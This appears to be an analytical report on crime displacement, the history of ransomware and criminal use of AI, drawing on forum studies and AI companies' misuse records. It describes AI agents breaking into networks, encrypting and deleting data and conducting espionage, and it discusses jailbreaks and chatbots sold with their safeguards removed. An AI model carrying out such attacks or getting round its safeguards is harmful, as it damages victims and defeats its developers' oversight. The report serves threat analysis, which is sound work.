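There is therefore fairly strong evidence that ordinary crime doesn't simply move elsewhere. It is less clear how far this applies to organised fraud or terrorism. Many burglars and car thieves act on opportunities near home and, like the bank robbers in the first section, can commit fewer crimes. A fraud business has staff to pay, and a terrorist group may see giving up as defeat. Online criminals can also reach new victims without travelling. These differences would make displacement more likely than in the studies Guerette and Bowers reviewed.

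### What blocking a method achieves

People often object that blocking a tool is useless because attackers will find another. For that to be true, nearly all of them must switch, and their new method must do about as much harm as the old one. Defenders of a measure sometimes make the opposite mistake and count all the harm once done with the blocked tool as harm prevented. Both errors are easier to see in a formula. If a measure stops n attacks, the harm it prevents is

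n × (h − d × r)

where h is the harm of each blocked attack, d is the share of attacks that reappear in another form, and r is the harm of each replacement.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a measure stops 100 attacks that would each have done 10 units of harm, and that each replacement attack does 15. If 40% of the attacks are replaced, the measure prevents 400 units of harm, compared with 1,000 if none were. It breaks even when two-thirds are replaced, and at 80% it adds 200 units of harm.

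Making one method of attack harder can increase total harm. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler argue that metal detectors seem to have increased casualties in the 1970s, because terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which hurt more people than hijackings did. Their argument depends on the kidnappers being people who would otherwise have hijacked planes, and the evidence is weakest on that point. With chip cards, the harm is financial whichever type of fraud criminals use, so the result depends almost entirely on how much fraud moved. Banks saved money if fraud would otherwise have continued to grow, but hardly any if it would only have kept pace with spending.

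In both cases, the attackers who switched seem to have chosen methods already in common use, which are easy to switch to. Terrorists were kidnapping people before 1973, and remote card fraud was already worth $3.40bn in 2015. Finding ways around the airport detectors took hijackers longer. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler date the new wave of hijackings that followed to between 1978 and 1981, starting five years after the detectors were introduced.

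For a threat model, this means the most likely replacement for a blocked method is the next most popular one. An untried capability becomes a more serious candidate when the familiar alternatives are also blocked or don't suit the attacker's purpose. For example, a terrorist group could kidnap a diplomat instead of hijacking a plane, but someone who wanted to fly to Cuba could not get there that way and so had a stronger reason to look for a way past the detectors.

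## Ransomware: a known method that spread only after payment became easy

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a computer or its files and demands money to unlock them. A criminal tried it in 1989 and two researchers published a sound design in 1996, but it became a common crime only around 2012. For much of that time, criminals were making money from malicious software but mostly avoided ransom demands, because the programs were hard to write, the money was hard to collect, and other methods paid well.

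### The 1989 disk and the 1996 design

In December 1989, somebody mailed several thousand floppy disks from London to computer users in Europe, Africa and Australia, according to the trade journal Virus Bulletin (1990). *The first-ever ransomware dropped 35 years ago disguised as a floppy*, a later Tom's Hardware article, puts the number at about 20,000. The disks offered advice about AIDS but also carried a program that eventually scrambled the computer's file names and told the owner to renew a software lease. The lease cost $189 for another 365 uses of the computer or $389 for the lifetime of its hard disk, payable to a company in Panama, according to the historians Mulvin and McKinney.

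The program left the files' contents intact, and the analyst Jim Bates soon produced free software that restored the original names. Bates called the idea "ingenious" and the programming "quite untidy". According to WeLiveSecurity's *A Trojan Anniversary* (2009), the scheme was also easy to trace because victims had to send money to a real address in Panama. Investigators identified an American biologist, Joseph Popp, but a British court found him unfit to plead and suspended the trial.

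An analyst could find the 1989 program's unlocking key inside the program itself. In 1996, Adam Young and Moti Yung, working at Columbia University, solved this problem by proposing public-key cryptography, in which one key locks the data and a different one unlocks it. The attacker keeps the unlocking key, so victims can't recover it by taking the program apart. Young and Yung also suggested that an attacker could demand electronic money.

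Young and Yung recall in *Cryptovirology* (2017) that some people took the threat seriously, while others said that no victim would ever pay or that attackers would gain no more than by wiping the disk. A reviewer of their 2004 book on the subject found it of "little practical use". Young and Yung blame this on resistance to new ideas. Although the critics underestimated what criminals could do, for years they were largely right about how criminals would behave. The attack depended on electronic money, which ordinary victims had no practical way to pay with in 1996.

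### What criminals did instead

Ransomware went out of fashion in the late 1990s and began to return only in 2005, according to O'Reilly's *Introduction to Ransomware*. The best-known early example of this return was GPCode, a file-encrypting program that first appeared in December 2004. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright (2020), in *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences*, think criminals came across the idea independently of the academic work. GPCode's creator made many mistakes before getting the encryption right, so lack of skill partly explains the delay.

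Criminals also had better ways to make money from infected computers. *Ransomware* (Hampton and Baig, 2015) describes how criminals stole banking passwords, rented out networks of infected computers and earned advertising revenue. These methods worked best when the computer's owner noticed nothing, because the infection could then keep earning money. A ransom demand revealed the infection and ended that income, so it was worthwhile only if it brought in more than the criminal could otherwise have earned from the same computer.

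Collecting a ransom also meant dealing with a payment company and staying in contact with the victim, which Hampton and Baig say made extortion too complicated and risky for most criminals. Some criminals still tried it for small sums. In 2011, a program in Russia locked people out of their computers until they called a premium-rate phone number, which cost about $12, according to *Ransomware*, a history by the security company Trend Micro.

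One of the alternatives collapsed the same year. Fraudsters had been scaring people into buying useless software to remove viruses that didn't exist, until a crackdown on the card payment services they used ended most of this fraud almost overnight. Hampton and Baig say extortion took off around 2012. Some of the fraudsters may have switched to it, since both crimes involve scaring a computer user into making a small payment. But Hampton and Baig don't track individual criminals, so the timing is the only evidence of a switch.

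### Prepaid vouchers, then Bitcoin

Ransomware began to spread before criminals adopted Bitcoin, the first widely used cryptocurrency, so Bitcoin can't explain the whole rise. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2015), by Kharraz, Robertson and colleagues, examined 1,359 ransomware samples from 2006 to 2014. Of these, 88% demanded prepaid vouchers, which people could buy with cash and which left little trace of who received the money. Another 10% used premium-rate phone numbers, and only 28 samples, or 2%, used Bitcoin. Four of the 15 ransomware families in the collection first appeared in 2012, a year before any of the strains in Hampton and Baig's survey accepted Bitcoin.

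Most of these programs were also crude. Only about 5% encrypted files, and most of the others just locked the screen. A convenient payment method was enough to make even crude ransomware worth using. These percentages are shares of samples, not of attacks or income, and one family supplied 38% of the samples.

Huang, Aliapoulios and colleagues note in *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end* (2018) that vouchers were available only in some countries, and that the companies issuing them had to obey local laws and might reverse a payment or help to trace it. Criminals who resold vouchers for cash also got less than their face value. Bitcoin payments were irreversible, and victims in most places could buy the currency. But every transaction was public, the price was volatile, and many victims didn't know how to get bitcoin.

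CryptoLocker, which received its first payments in September 2013, combined Bitcoin with encryption that victims couldn't break. It infected about 250,000 computers, according to Kharraz and colleagues. Cautious estimates of its income range from $300,000 to more than $1 million. In 2014 an international police operation shut down the network that spread it, but by then other criminals were copying it.

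Security experts still disagreed in 2016 about why ransomware had surged. Some credited Bitcoin, while others objected that semi-anonymous payment had existed for years without causing a surge (Miessler, 2016, *My Explanation for the Sudden Rise in Ransomware*). The objection is only partly right, because payment vouchers did support a first wave of ransomware. But CryptoLocker introduced sound encryption and Bitcoin together, so we can't tell from its success which mattered more.

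Hampton and Baig argue that ransomware required a combination of strong encryption, anonymous communication and untraceable payment. They name CTB-Locker, which they date to July 2014, as the first program to combine all three. But attacks had already increased by more than 500% in 2013, so criminals evidently didn't need all three to get started.

Nobody knows how much ransomware operators earned. Several papers repeat an estimate of $1 billion a year, but Huang and colleagues could trace only about $16 million in likely payments over two years. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (Paquet-Clouston, 2018) traced at least $12.8 million to 35 ransomware families between 2013 and mid-2017, most of it to a few of them. Both figures are minimums because researchers can't find every payment address, but the $1 billion estimate has little direct support.

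### From individuals to organisations

Huang and colleagues traced payments from 19,750 likely victims, who paid an average of about $810 each. In 2016 the Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center paid $17,000, about 21 times that average. By 2019 attackers had also hit the cities of Atlanta and Baltimore, and that year ransomware affected more than 1,000 American schools.

This change owed little to new technology. In *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that the attacks of the late 2010s relied on many elements that banking malware had used for nearly a decade. They attribute the growth to changes in the business. Criminals chose victims who could afford larger ransoms, ran each attack manually and adjusted the demand to the victim. They also specialised in different parts of the work and built recognisable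 brands.

Brands matter because a victim who doesn't trust the criminals to restore the files has no reason to pay. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues cite survey estimates suggesting that up to 40% of CryptoLocker's victims paid, and that about two-thirds of those got their files back. Using a small survey at the University of Kent, they also estimate that criminals could roughly double their profits just by setting ransoms better.

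| Date | New technology | New business practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | A program that scrambles file names | Payment by post to Panama |
| 1996 | A design that keeps the unlocking key from the victim | Electronic money, only as a proposal |
| 2004–2011 | Encryption of files, often done badly | Small payments, some by premium-rate phone call |
| 2012 | Little; most programs only lock the screen | Prepaid vouchers in wide use |
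| 2013 | Sound encryption in a large criminal campaign | Bitcoin alongside vouchers |
| 2014–2017 | Anonymous networks to hide the attackers' servers | Ready-made kits and ransomware services for hire |
| Late 2010s | Little | Organisations as victims, specialised roles and brands |
| Around 2022 | Little | Stealing data and threatening to release it becomes normal |

### How adoption becomes sudden

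Under the payback rule, attackers in similar positions switch at about the same time. To see how much their similarity matters, suppose each criminal group switches to ransomware once ransomware earns a certain percentage more than the group's current method. That percentage is higher for groups that face large switching costs, expect to be out of business soon or doubt that ransomware will work.

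If required advantages follow a bell curve, the share of groups that switch is

share = Φ((a − m) / s)

where a is the actual advantage, m is the average required advantage, s is the standard deviation (a measure of how much groups differ) and Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

In an invented example, groups require an average advantage of 30% before they switch, with a standard deviation of 5 points. About 2% of groups switch when the actual advantage is 20%, half switch at 30%, and 98% switch at 40%. If the standard deviation is 20 points instead, increasing the advantage from 20% to 40% raises adoption only from 31% to 69%.

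A group with a good programmer can start using ransomware cheaply, while one without has to find and pay somebody. This difference matters much less once anyone can rent the software. Suppose a rental service lowers the average advantage that groups require before they use ransomware from 30% to 15%, and the standard deviation from 20 points to 5. If ransomware's actual advantage remains 20% after the service's fee, the share of groups using it rises from 31% to 84%, even though the crime is no more profitable than before.

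Imitation has a similar effect, because each success makes other criminals less doubtful. Suppose that whenever another 10% of groups switch, the required advantage falls by one point for everyone. The last column below adds this to the example with a standard deviation of 5:

| Actual advantage | Standard deviation 20 | Standard deviation 5 | Standard deviation 5, with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
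| 20% | 31% | 2% | 3% |
| 24% | 38% | 12% | 23% |
| 26% | 42% | 21% | 77% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 40% | 69% | 98% | Almost 100% |

When groups imitate each other, raising the advantage from 24% to 26% increases adoption from 23% to 77%, because each group that switches persuades others, who persuade more. Without imitation, the same change increases adoption only from 12% to 21%.

Yet at an advantage of 20%, imitation makes almost no difference, so an observer at that point could not tell how steep the rise would be. The observer could also infer little from low use about how far away the rise is. If groups require an average advantage of 30% before they switch, with a standard deviation of 5 points, adoption is 2% at an advantage of 20%. Adoption is also 2% at that point if they require 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. For half the groups to switch, the advantage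 would have to grow by 10 points in the first case and 40 in the second.

Ransomware seems to have risen steeply in this way. Hampton and Baig listed 29 frequently cited strains, of which two appeared in 2010 and 2011 combined and 16 between the start of 2013 and September 2015. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues describe a rapid increase in new strains, along with kits and services for hire, after the widely reported success of CryptoLocker. Young and Yung saw a cycle in which news coverage of attacks attracted more criminals, who carried out more attacks.

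Criminals who imitated CryptoLocker may well have expected too much from ransomware. They had heard about CryptoLocker's success, but many of the later programs contained errors that let victims recover their files for free, and these programs earned little or nothing. A method can therefore spread quickly even if the average newcomer does badly. Still, nobody measured how large an advantage criminals required before switching to ransomware. A better payment method may have increased the actual advantage so much that even very different groups switched at about the same time.

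### Lyne and MacColl's case against an AI revolution

Lyne and MacColl use this history to argue that AI will not transform ransomware in the near future. In their view, criminals usually innovate because an existing source of income dries up, not because a new tool appears. Most are followers who see little reason to spend time and take risks while their current method still makes money.

They also argue that ransomware groups already have access to more victims than they can handle. When the group Cl0p used a single software flaw to steal data from more than a thousand organisations, it showed signs of struggling to manage so many victims. If so, AI that finds more flaws or breaks into more networks would add little to the group's income. In leaked chats, members of another group, Black Basta, discussed using ChatGPT for everyday jobs such as writing phishing emails and fixing software.

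Lyne and MacColl expect AI to matter more after the break-in. Ransomware groups steal huge amounts of disorganised data and often lack the time or the English to read it. One group, FulcrumSec, has already used a language model to search stolen data for material that would pressure a victim during negotiations. A criminal marketplace for data stolen in ransomware attacks opened in March 2026.

The argument is convincing for established groups with a good income, but it relies too much on old methods failing. Under the decision rule, a group can also switch because the new method improves, as ransomware did when Bitcoin made payment easier. Lyne and MacColl themselves list cryptocurrency among the causes of ransomware's growth, and banking fraud didn't have to collapse first. The argument also applies less to newcomers, who have no ransomware income to protect.

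Cl0p's difficulties could even support the opposite conclusion. If a shortage of staff limits how many victims a group can extort, AI that negotiates and sorts data would remove that limit, and access to more victims would become valuable again. Lyne and MacColl accept that AI might ease such constraints, but they see little evidence that groups are using it successfully this way.

### JADEPUFFER

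On 1 July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it called the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by an AI agent. The report, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), takes its title from the name it gave the operator. The agent broke into one server and used it to attack another, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted databases and left a ransom note. None of the individual techniques was new.

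Earlier cases lacked some part of this. Trend Micro points out that PromptLock, described as AI-powered ransomware in August 2025, never attacked a real victim. It was a prototype by researchers at New York University, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. Criminals released GPCode about eight years after Young and Yung's paper, whereas JADEPUFFER appeared less than a year after PromptLock. But file-encrypting ransomware did not make serious money until nearly a decade after GPCode, and JADEPUFFER's operator may not have made any.

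Clark has strong evidence that an AI did the work. The agent issued more than 600 separate sets of commands, full of comments explaining their purpose, and once went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. That doesn't rule out human supervision. Clark later clarified that a person had chosen the victim, set up the infrastructure and found the initial credentials, according to IT Pro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*. Lyne and MacColl say a human oversaw the attack at every stage, but in Clark's account the agent controlled everything after the preparations.

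The operator's competence is even more doubtful. The agent generated a random encryption key and never saved it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from the currency's documentation. The agent may have reproduced it from its training data, but the address also belongs to a working account, and Clark couldn't rule out that the operator controlled it. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, comparing the operator's behaviour to an amateur's.

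Clark concludes that anyone who can pay to run an agent can now run ransomware, and that this may cost almost nothing if the operator uses a stolen AI account. That is fair as a conclusion about doing damage, since an apparently unskilled person destroyed a company's data, and the victim's loss is the same whether or not the attacker profits. But making money requires a way to collect it and something to give back in return, and JADEPUFFER may have had neither. The 1989 disk had a similar weakness, but JADEPUFFER's would be much easier to fix because it wouldn't require inventing a new currency.

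The operator returned within weeks. Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, reports a follow-up campaign using software built to destroy AI model files. Victims have little reason to pay if their files are destroyed, so this too looks more like a threat to data than a successful business.

Whether many criminals copy JADEPUFFER may depend on services for hire, as the spread of ransomware did in the 2010s. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reports that underground markets already sell AI models with their safeguards removed and AI-powered hacking services. But in the summer of 2026, the security company ZeroFox had not yet seen anyone selling a packaged toolkit for attacks by AI agents. It considered the agents unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that didn't work. ZeroFox expected the next such campaign to come from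 an unknown or little-known attacker, which would fit the idea that people with no established income try new methods first.

In November 2026 the security company Bitdefender described an attack on European schools by 3AM, an existing ransomware group. According to Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, a human operator carried out some parts of the attack and an AI agent carried out others, which the company had not seen in any earlier investigation. This fits Lyne and MacColl's expectation that AI will add to existing operations before it replaces them. The case may also be a better guide than JADEPUFFER to how AI agents could become profitable, because an established group already knows how to negotiate and get paid.

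## What cybercrime forums show about AI since ChatGPT

We can't tell from JADEPUFFER and 3AM how many other criminals use AI, or how many tried it and gave up. Online forums are a better place to look, because people there ask for tools, sell them and complain when they don't work. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied these discussions from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to July 2026. They found plenty of interest in AI but little sign that it had changed the business of hacking. Novices were already using other people's scripts. AI caught on mainly in ordinary programming and in money-making schemes that people had automated long before.

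### How the researchers chose what to read

The posts come from CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has copied from underground forums and chat channels. Some forums cover cybercrime in general, while others specialise in subjects such as stolen accounts, video game cheating or romance scams.

Hughes and colleagues searched for AI-related words and kept every thread with at least one matching post. This gave them 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025, or 97,895 after they removed those that began before November 2022. The search terms included common words such as "model" and "prompt", so many of these threads probably had little to do with AI.

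They then used software that groups similar texts by topic. Of the 122 topics it found, 11 concerned AI, and threads on these never exceeded 100 a month. That is probably an undercount, since the software couldn't assign a topic to 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI.

The researchers read 3,203 threads closely. They picked 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and an AI model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about AI-assisted coding. The model's selection alone made coding look like the main use of AI, because the model hadn't been asked to find other uses. The random samples showed that those other uses were far more common.

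They later extended the collection to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. The extension added only seven months but increased the collection by 79%, to 175,290 threads. People may have been talking about AI much more, or the Centre may have changed which forums it copied.

### Why novices preferred ready-made scripts

A novice who wants to break into accounts needs a working tool, and the forums have supplied such tools for years. Developers sell their scripts, then often give them away once the scripts become less effective. Many customers don't need to run a tool at all, because providers found it more profitable to sell attacks as a service than to sell programs and help buyers set them up.

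AI coding help has to compete with ready-made scripts, which somebody else has already got working. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in plain language and letting an AI system write it, with little attention to the code itself. If the program fails, the user has to work out what went wrong and what to ask for next, and forum members repeatedly said that beginners couldn't do this.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice would need 60 hours to write a tool alone or 20 hours with AI, but only 2 hours to find a ready-made one. AI cuts the writing time by two-thirds, but the novice would still use the ready-made tool. A trial that compared novices writing the tool with and without AI would find a large uplift in a task that few of them would otherwise choose to do.

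Some sellers offered novices chatbots without safeguards, which Hughes and colleagues call "Dark AI". Many forum members asked for free access to these products and speculated about what the chatbots could do. But the researchers found no significant evidence that novices had learned from them or used them to make working tools. WormGPT, one of the best known, never appeared in more than about 25 threads at a time. In 2024, people who said they had developed one of these products admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot, and that users could get equally good results from ChatGPT.

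### What skilled users did with AI

Forum members who could already program used to search the web for error messages and copy code from question-and-answer sites. Switching to AI took almost no effort. It did the same job faster, and they knew enough to catch its mistakes. Because their requests looked like any other programmer's, they seldom needed a jailbreak (a way to make a model ignore its safeguards).

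Most of the success stories with AI came from members' day jobs and hobbies. In threads up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or make malware meaningfully better. Faster programming also has a limited effect on a criminal business, because most of the work is administration, dealing with customers and collecting money.

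From January 2026, many more forum members began to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for coding, as legitimate programmers were doing. They still used it mostly for generic programming, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others announced that they had finished a project with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. They could now produce software with little effort but still lacked customers willing to pay for it.

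Members also reported that prices for software work were falling and freelance jobs were becoming scarce. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a summary of the research, warns that losing IT jobs could push people towards crime. On Becker's account of crime, AI could do this by making honest work less rewarding, even if it made no attack easier. There is little evidence of this yet. Crime may not pay well either, since forum members in 2026 described taking low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud.

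### Why low-margin schemes adopted AI most

Uptake was strongest in schemes that earn a tiny amount many times over. In one common type, people fill websites with text, push them up Google's search rankings and collect advertising money. Others run social media bots, sell AI-written e-books or use AI to talk to more romance-scam victims at once.

Labour costs matter a great deal in these schemes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a batch of web pages earns $10 and costs $9 in labour, leaving $1 of profit. If AI cuts the labour cost by a third, the profit rises to $4. In a more lucrative fraud that earns $10 and costs $3 in labour, the same one-third cut would only raise the profit from $7 to $8.

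But AI also reduced what the pages could earn. Website owners complained that they were losing visitors because people were asking chatbots instead of searching and Google had put AI summaries above its search results. If the batch of pages now earns $7, the owner loses $2 without AI and makes $1 with it, the same profit as before either change. In terms of the decision rule, the old method became less profitable as the new one became cheaper. Hughes and colleagues found that many owners were using AI to produce more pages because each one earned less.

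None of these schemes was fully automated. People still had to edit the text and manage their accounts so that platforms wouldn't remove them, and they often earned a few hundred dollars a week. Some romance scammers also said they were losing victims because lonely people could talk to chatbots instead.

Other evidence also indicates that criminals mostly use AI for routine work. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes AI as a way to speed up everyday tasks. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) studied fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread and found AI in only 8 of more than 1,000 events in which people carried out frauds or extracted the money.

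### Cybercrime as a start-up business

Hughes and colleagues interpret these results with a theory from Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, who compare cybercriminals to people running technology start-ups. A new kind of crime has to pass through six stages before it becomes a large business, and it can stall at any of them. The forum evidence on AI fits the stages roughly as follows:

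| Stage | What it means | AI on the forums |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The necessary technology and services exist | Met since late 2022, mostly by legitimate companies |
| Barriers to entry | A newcomer needs certain skills or resources | Still high for writing attack tools, lower for text and images |
| Paths to scale | One success can become many | Clearest for websites, bots and messages |
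| Bottlenecks | Something slows the growth | Editing, managing accounts and finding customers |
| Weak defence | Defenders are absent or ineffective | Only partly true, because safeguards and platforms block some uses |
| Saturation | Competition sets a limit | Too many sellers, fewer website visitors and warier victims |

As Anderson and colleagues explain on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, criminal start-ups can't raise venture capital and have to fund new products from their profits, with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". This makes a large switching cost hard to afford, even when it would eventually pay off. It also helps explain why forum members used mainstream chatbots and didn't try to build their own.

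Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures. In the more extreme one, which they call "Stand-Alone Complex" after a Japanese science-fiction series, somebody sells a package of AI agents that do the jobs criminals now divide among specialised businesses, so one person can run the whole operation. That would remove several bottlenecks, but the new operators would soon be competing for the same infected computers and customers.

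In the milder future, "vibercrime", coding assistants would help more beginners get in and let each skilled programmer maintain more projects. Criminal businesses would otherwise work much as they do now. More bad software would be for sale, and its sellers wouldn't understand it well enough to fix it.

The researchers found traces of both but think even vibercrime may overstate what had happened, because novices still faced much the same barrier. Up to the end of 2025, they found no market for AI services that would set up servers, manage networks of infected computers or move stolen money. In 2026 people began to discuss AI agents, mostly for dull administrative work and running bots.

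Hughes and colleagues found no practical discussion in the forums of exploiting companies' use of AI, apart from some talk of poorly made websites. The University of Edinburgh summary says the immediate danger is that companies will adopt badly secured AI systems that criminals can attack with little skill. That may be right, but the forums don't provide evidence for it.

### Safeguards or better alternatives?

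Hughes and colleagues attribute low use partly to ready-made scripts and partly to AI companies' safeguards, which they conclude are working even though their paper is very critical of the industry. Jailbreaks were easy to find at first, but from late 2024 forum members complained that they had become scarce and usually stopped working within a week. Some people turned to models they could run on their own computers, where companies can't update the safeguards, but these models were slower, needed a lot of computing power and gave worse answers.

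In 2023, a seller on one forum charged $1 for each fake nude image of a real woman. The researchers reason that people pay for such a service only if they can't easily make the images themselves, so tracking the price could show how well safeguards are working.

If criminals leave AI unused mainly because they have better alternatives, removing the safeguards should make little difference, but if the safeguards are the main reason, use should jump. Dark AI, whose sellers had removed the safeguards, is an imperfect test of this. Buyers still found it of little use, but the developers of the withdrawn product said they had built it on GPT-J, a small and already old model. Buyers may have rejected it because it was bad, and might have behaved differently with an unrestricted version of a strong model.

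The pattern of adoption doesn't settle the question either. AI spread furthest in ordinary programming and website text, where safeguards seldom interfere, but AI could also save a lot of work on these tasks. People kept looking for jailbreaks, which suggests that scripts didn't satisfy everyone, although some of these people were probably just curious.

The two explanations can also both be true. In the earlier example, the novice needs 20 hours with AI and 2 with a ready-made script, so an extra hour spent getting round a safeguard doesn't affect which one they choose. That hour could change the decision for somebody who has no suitable script, or for a task where AI is only slightly better than the alternative. Safeguards therefore prevent the most misuse when attackers are close to switching between AI and another method.

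A better test would use a strong model without effective safeguards. The August 2026 attack on print-management software, which ran on an open-weight model, came close, but one operator is weak evidence about novices in general. If such models become widely available and most novices still choose scripts, safeguards can't have been the main obstacle.

### Learning crime from other people

Some predictions assume that a chatbot willing to teach hacking would produce many new hackers. Criminologists have long thought that people learn crime from each other. As Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) summarise the theory in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, people are more likely to offend if they spend time with others who offend and approve of offending, and if they expect more reward than punishment.

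Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers valued company and belonging as much as knowledge. Members were annoyed when others filled the forums with AI-written posts, and one complained that they came for human interaction. Even the long threads about Dark AI seemed to be mostly a shared pastime. A chatbot that can explain how something works still can't give a beginner friends or a reputation among other hackers.

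However, the forums are a biased place to test this, because people who are happy to learn alone from a chatbot have less reason to join one. The study would therefore tend to miss the people for whom learning from AI works best.

### What forum posts leave out

Anyone can join the forums in CrimeBB, so they contain many beginners and few members of serious criminal groups. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see invitation-only forums or private conversations, but argue that if AI had brought large gains, somebody would have started selling tools or guides on the open forums. This is a good argument about mass-market products, since criminals did openly sell exploit kits and ransomware services, but it is weaker for methods that earn more when kept secret.

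A lack of discussion can also mean either that a method works or that it doesn't. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, and the researchers suggest that people stopped asking because the methods had begun to work. Yet they take the lack of discussion about AI-written attack tools as a sign that those didn't work. They have some grounds for the distinction, because people had reported successes with articles before the discussion declined, but the number of posts alone is consistent with either explanation.

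Dupont and colleagues drew on a wider range of forums, because their data came from a security company that also monitors invitation-only ones. They studied 163 conversations among 1,661 people on 21 forums between January and July 2025, and found growing curiosity about AI along with doubts about whether it worked and whether it was safe for criminals to use. *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, a Help Net Security article on the same research, reports that people who discussed malware stressed the need for technical expertise, much as people did in the CrimeBB threads.

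But Help Net Security also mentions several elite forums that had opened AI sections, people offering help with AI models by the hour, and software to help staff at fraudulent call centres. These look like the beginnings of the market that Hughes and colleagues expected but mostly didn't find. The 163 conversations can't show how common such services were, because the researchers selected only conversations about the criminal use of AI. The conversations do suggest that the open forums give a late or incomplete picture of what better-organised criminals are doing.

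The study's data also stop on 10 July 2026, before the August attack, 3AM's use of an agent, and the release of the year's strongest models. Most of the detailed reading covers 2025 and earlier, and the 2026 update is based on 575 threads. The study is strong evidence that AI had not transformed crime on open forums by the middle of 2026, but weak evidence about what skilled groups were doing in private. AI companies can see some of that private activity in their own records of misuse, which include people who never post on a forum.

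## Attackers caught using AI in 2025 and 2026

The attacks in AI companies' misuse records are far more serious than anything in the forum study. But the records leave out attackers the companies didn't catch, and the companies choose which cases to publish.

### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studpies 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The researchers kept only accounts with enough detail to match the person's activity to a public catalogue of attack methods, so the sample isn't random, even among banned accounts. It probably over-represents people who did a lot before Anthropic stopped them.

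The researchers gave each account a score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm they wanted, and how much harm followed or could have followed. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so the risk is zero if any factor is zero. Because this score is a sum, someone who builds working malware but never uses it can still score high. The score measures how worrying an account is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

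The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Most people used AI to prepare for attacks, and 69% used it to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between computers inside a network they had entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, partly because the scoring gives such activities more weight.

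One suspected state group, which Anthropic exposed in November 2025, scored 100, the maximum. It used 30 methods from the catalogue, no more than some low-risk accounts did. It received that score because an AI agent carried out whole stages of its attacks on governments and critical infrastructure in several countries.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise from 33% to 56%. In principle, it could explain the whole rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk accounts misuse a model in each half-year. If the company catches 10% of both kinds, it bans 100 low-risk and 50 higher-risk accounts, so a third of the banned accounts are higher-risk. If it later catches 25% of the higher-risk accounts and still 10% of the low-risk ones, it bans 125 higher-risk and 100 low-risk accounts. The higher-risk share rises to 56%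 without any change in users' behaviour.

Requests for help with developing tools fell by 12% and with phishing by 8.6%, while requests for help with some tasks that attackers carry out after a break-in became more common. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that attackers were changing their behavior. But a company that had become better at spotting people inside networks would see the same shift, so one company's records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

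### Five groups and their next-best options

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company calls them its most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical. None of the cyberattacks involved Anthropic's most capable models.

| Attackers | Work they gave to AI | What they would probably have done without it |
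|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies whose activity matches reports on a known state group | Rebuilding tools that security products had detected, running phishing campaigns, sorting stolen data | Spied on the same targets with more staff, and lost more time after each detection |
| A Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates | Looking for unknown flaws in security products, scouting government networks | Relied on known flaws, or found fewer new ones |
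| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Finding exposed credentials, exploring unfamiliar systems, extracting data | Carried out the same thefts and extortion at fewer companies |
| Russian-speaking criminals who had attacked hotel-booking companies | Attacking about 30 AI companies in four days | Gone on attacking booking and payment companies |
| A French-speaking activist working alone | Breaking into political organisations, building a database that identified supporters of a political movement | Attacked fewer organisations, or republished data that others had stolen |

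The last column is inferred from what each group wanted and, where known, what it had done before. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm is caused with AI than without it, but nobody could observe these attackers working without AI.

Without AI, most of the five would probably have carried out a smaller or slower version of the same attack. Anthropic found that none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, and used AI to do work that used to require a team. One ShinyHunters affiliate collected login data from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly everything. People still chose the victims, reviewed the results and collected the money.

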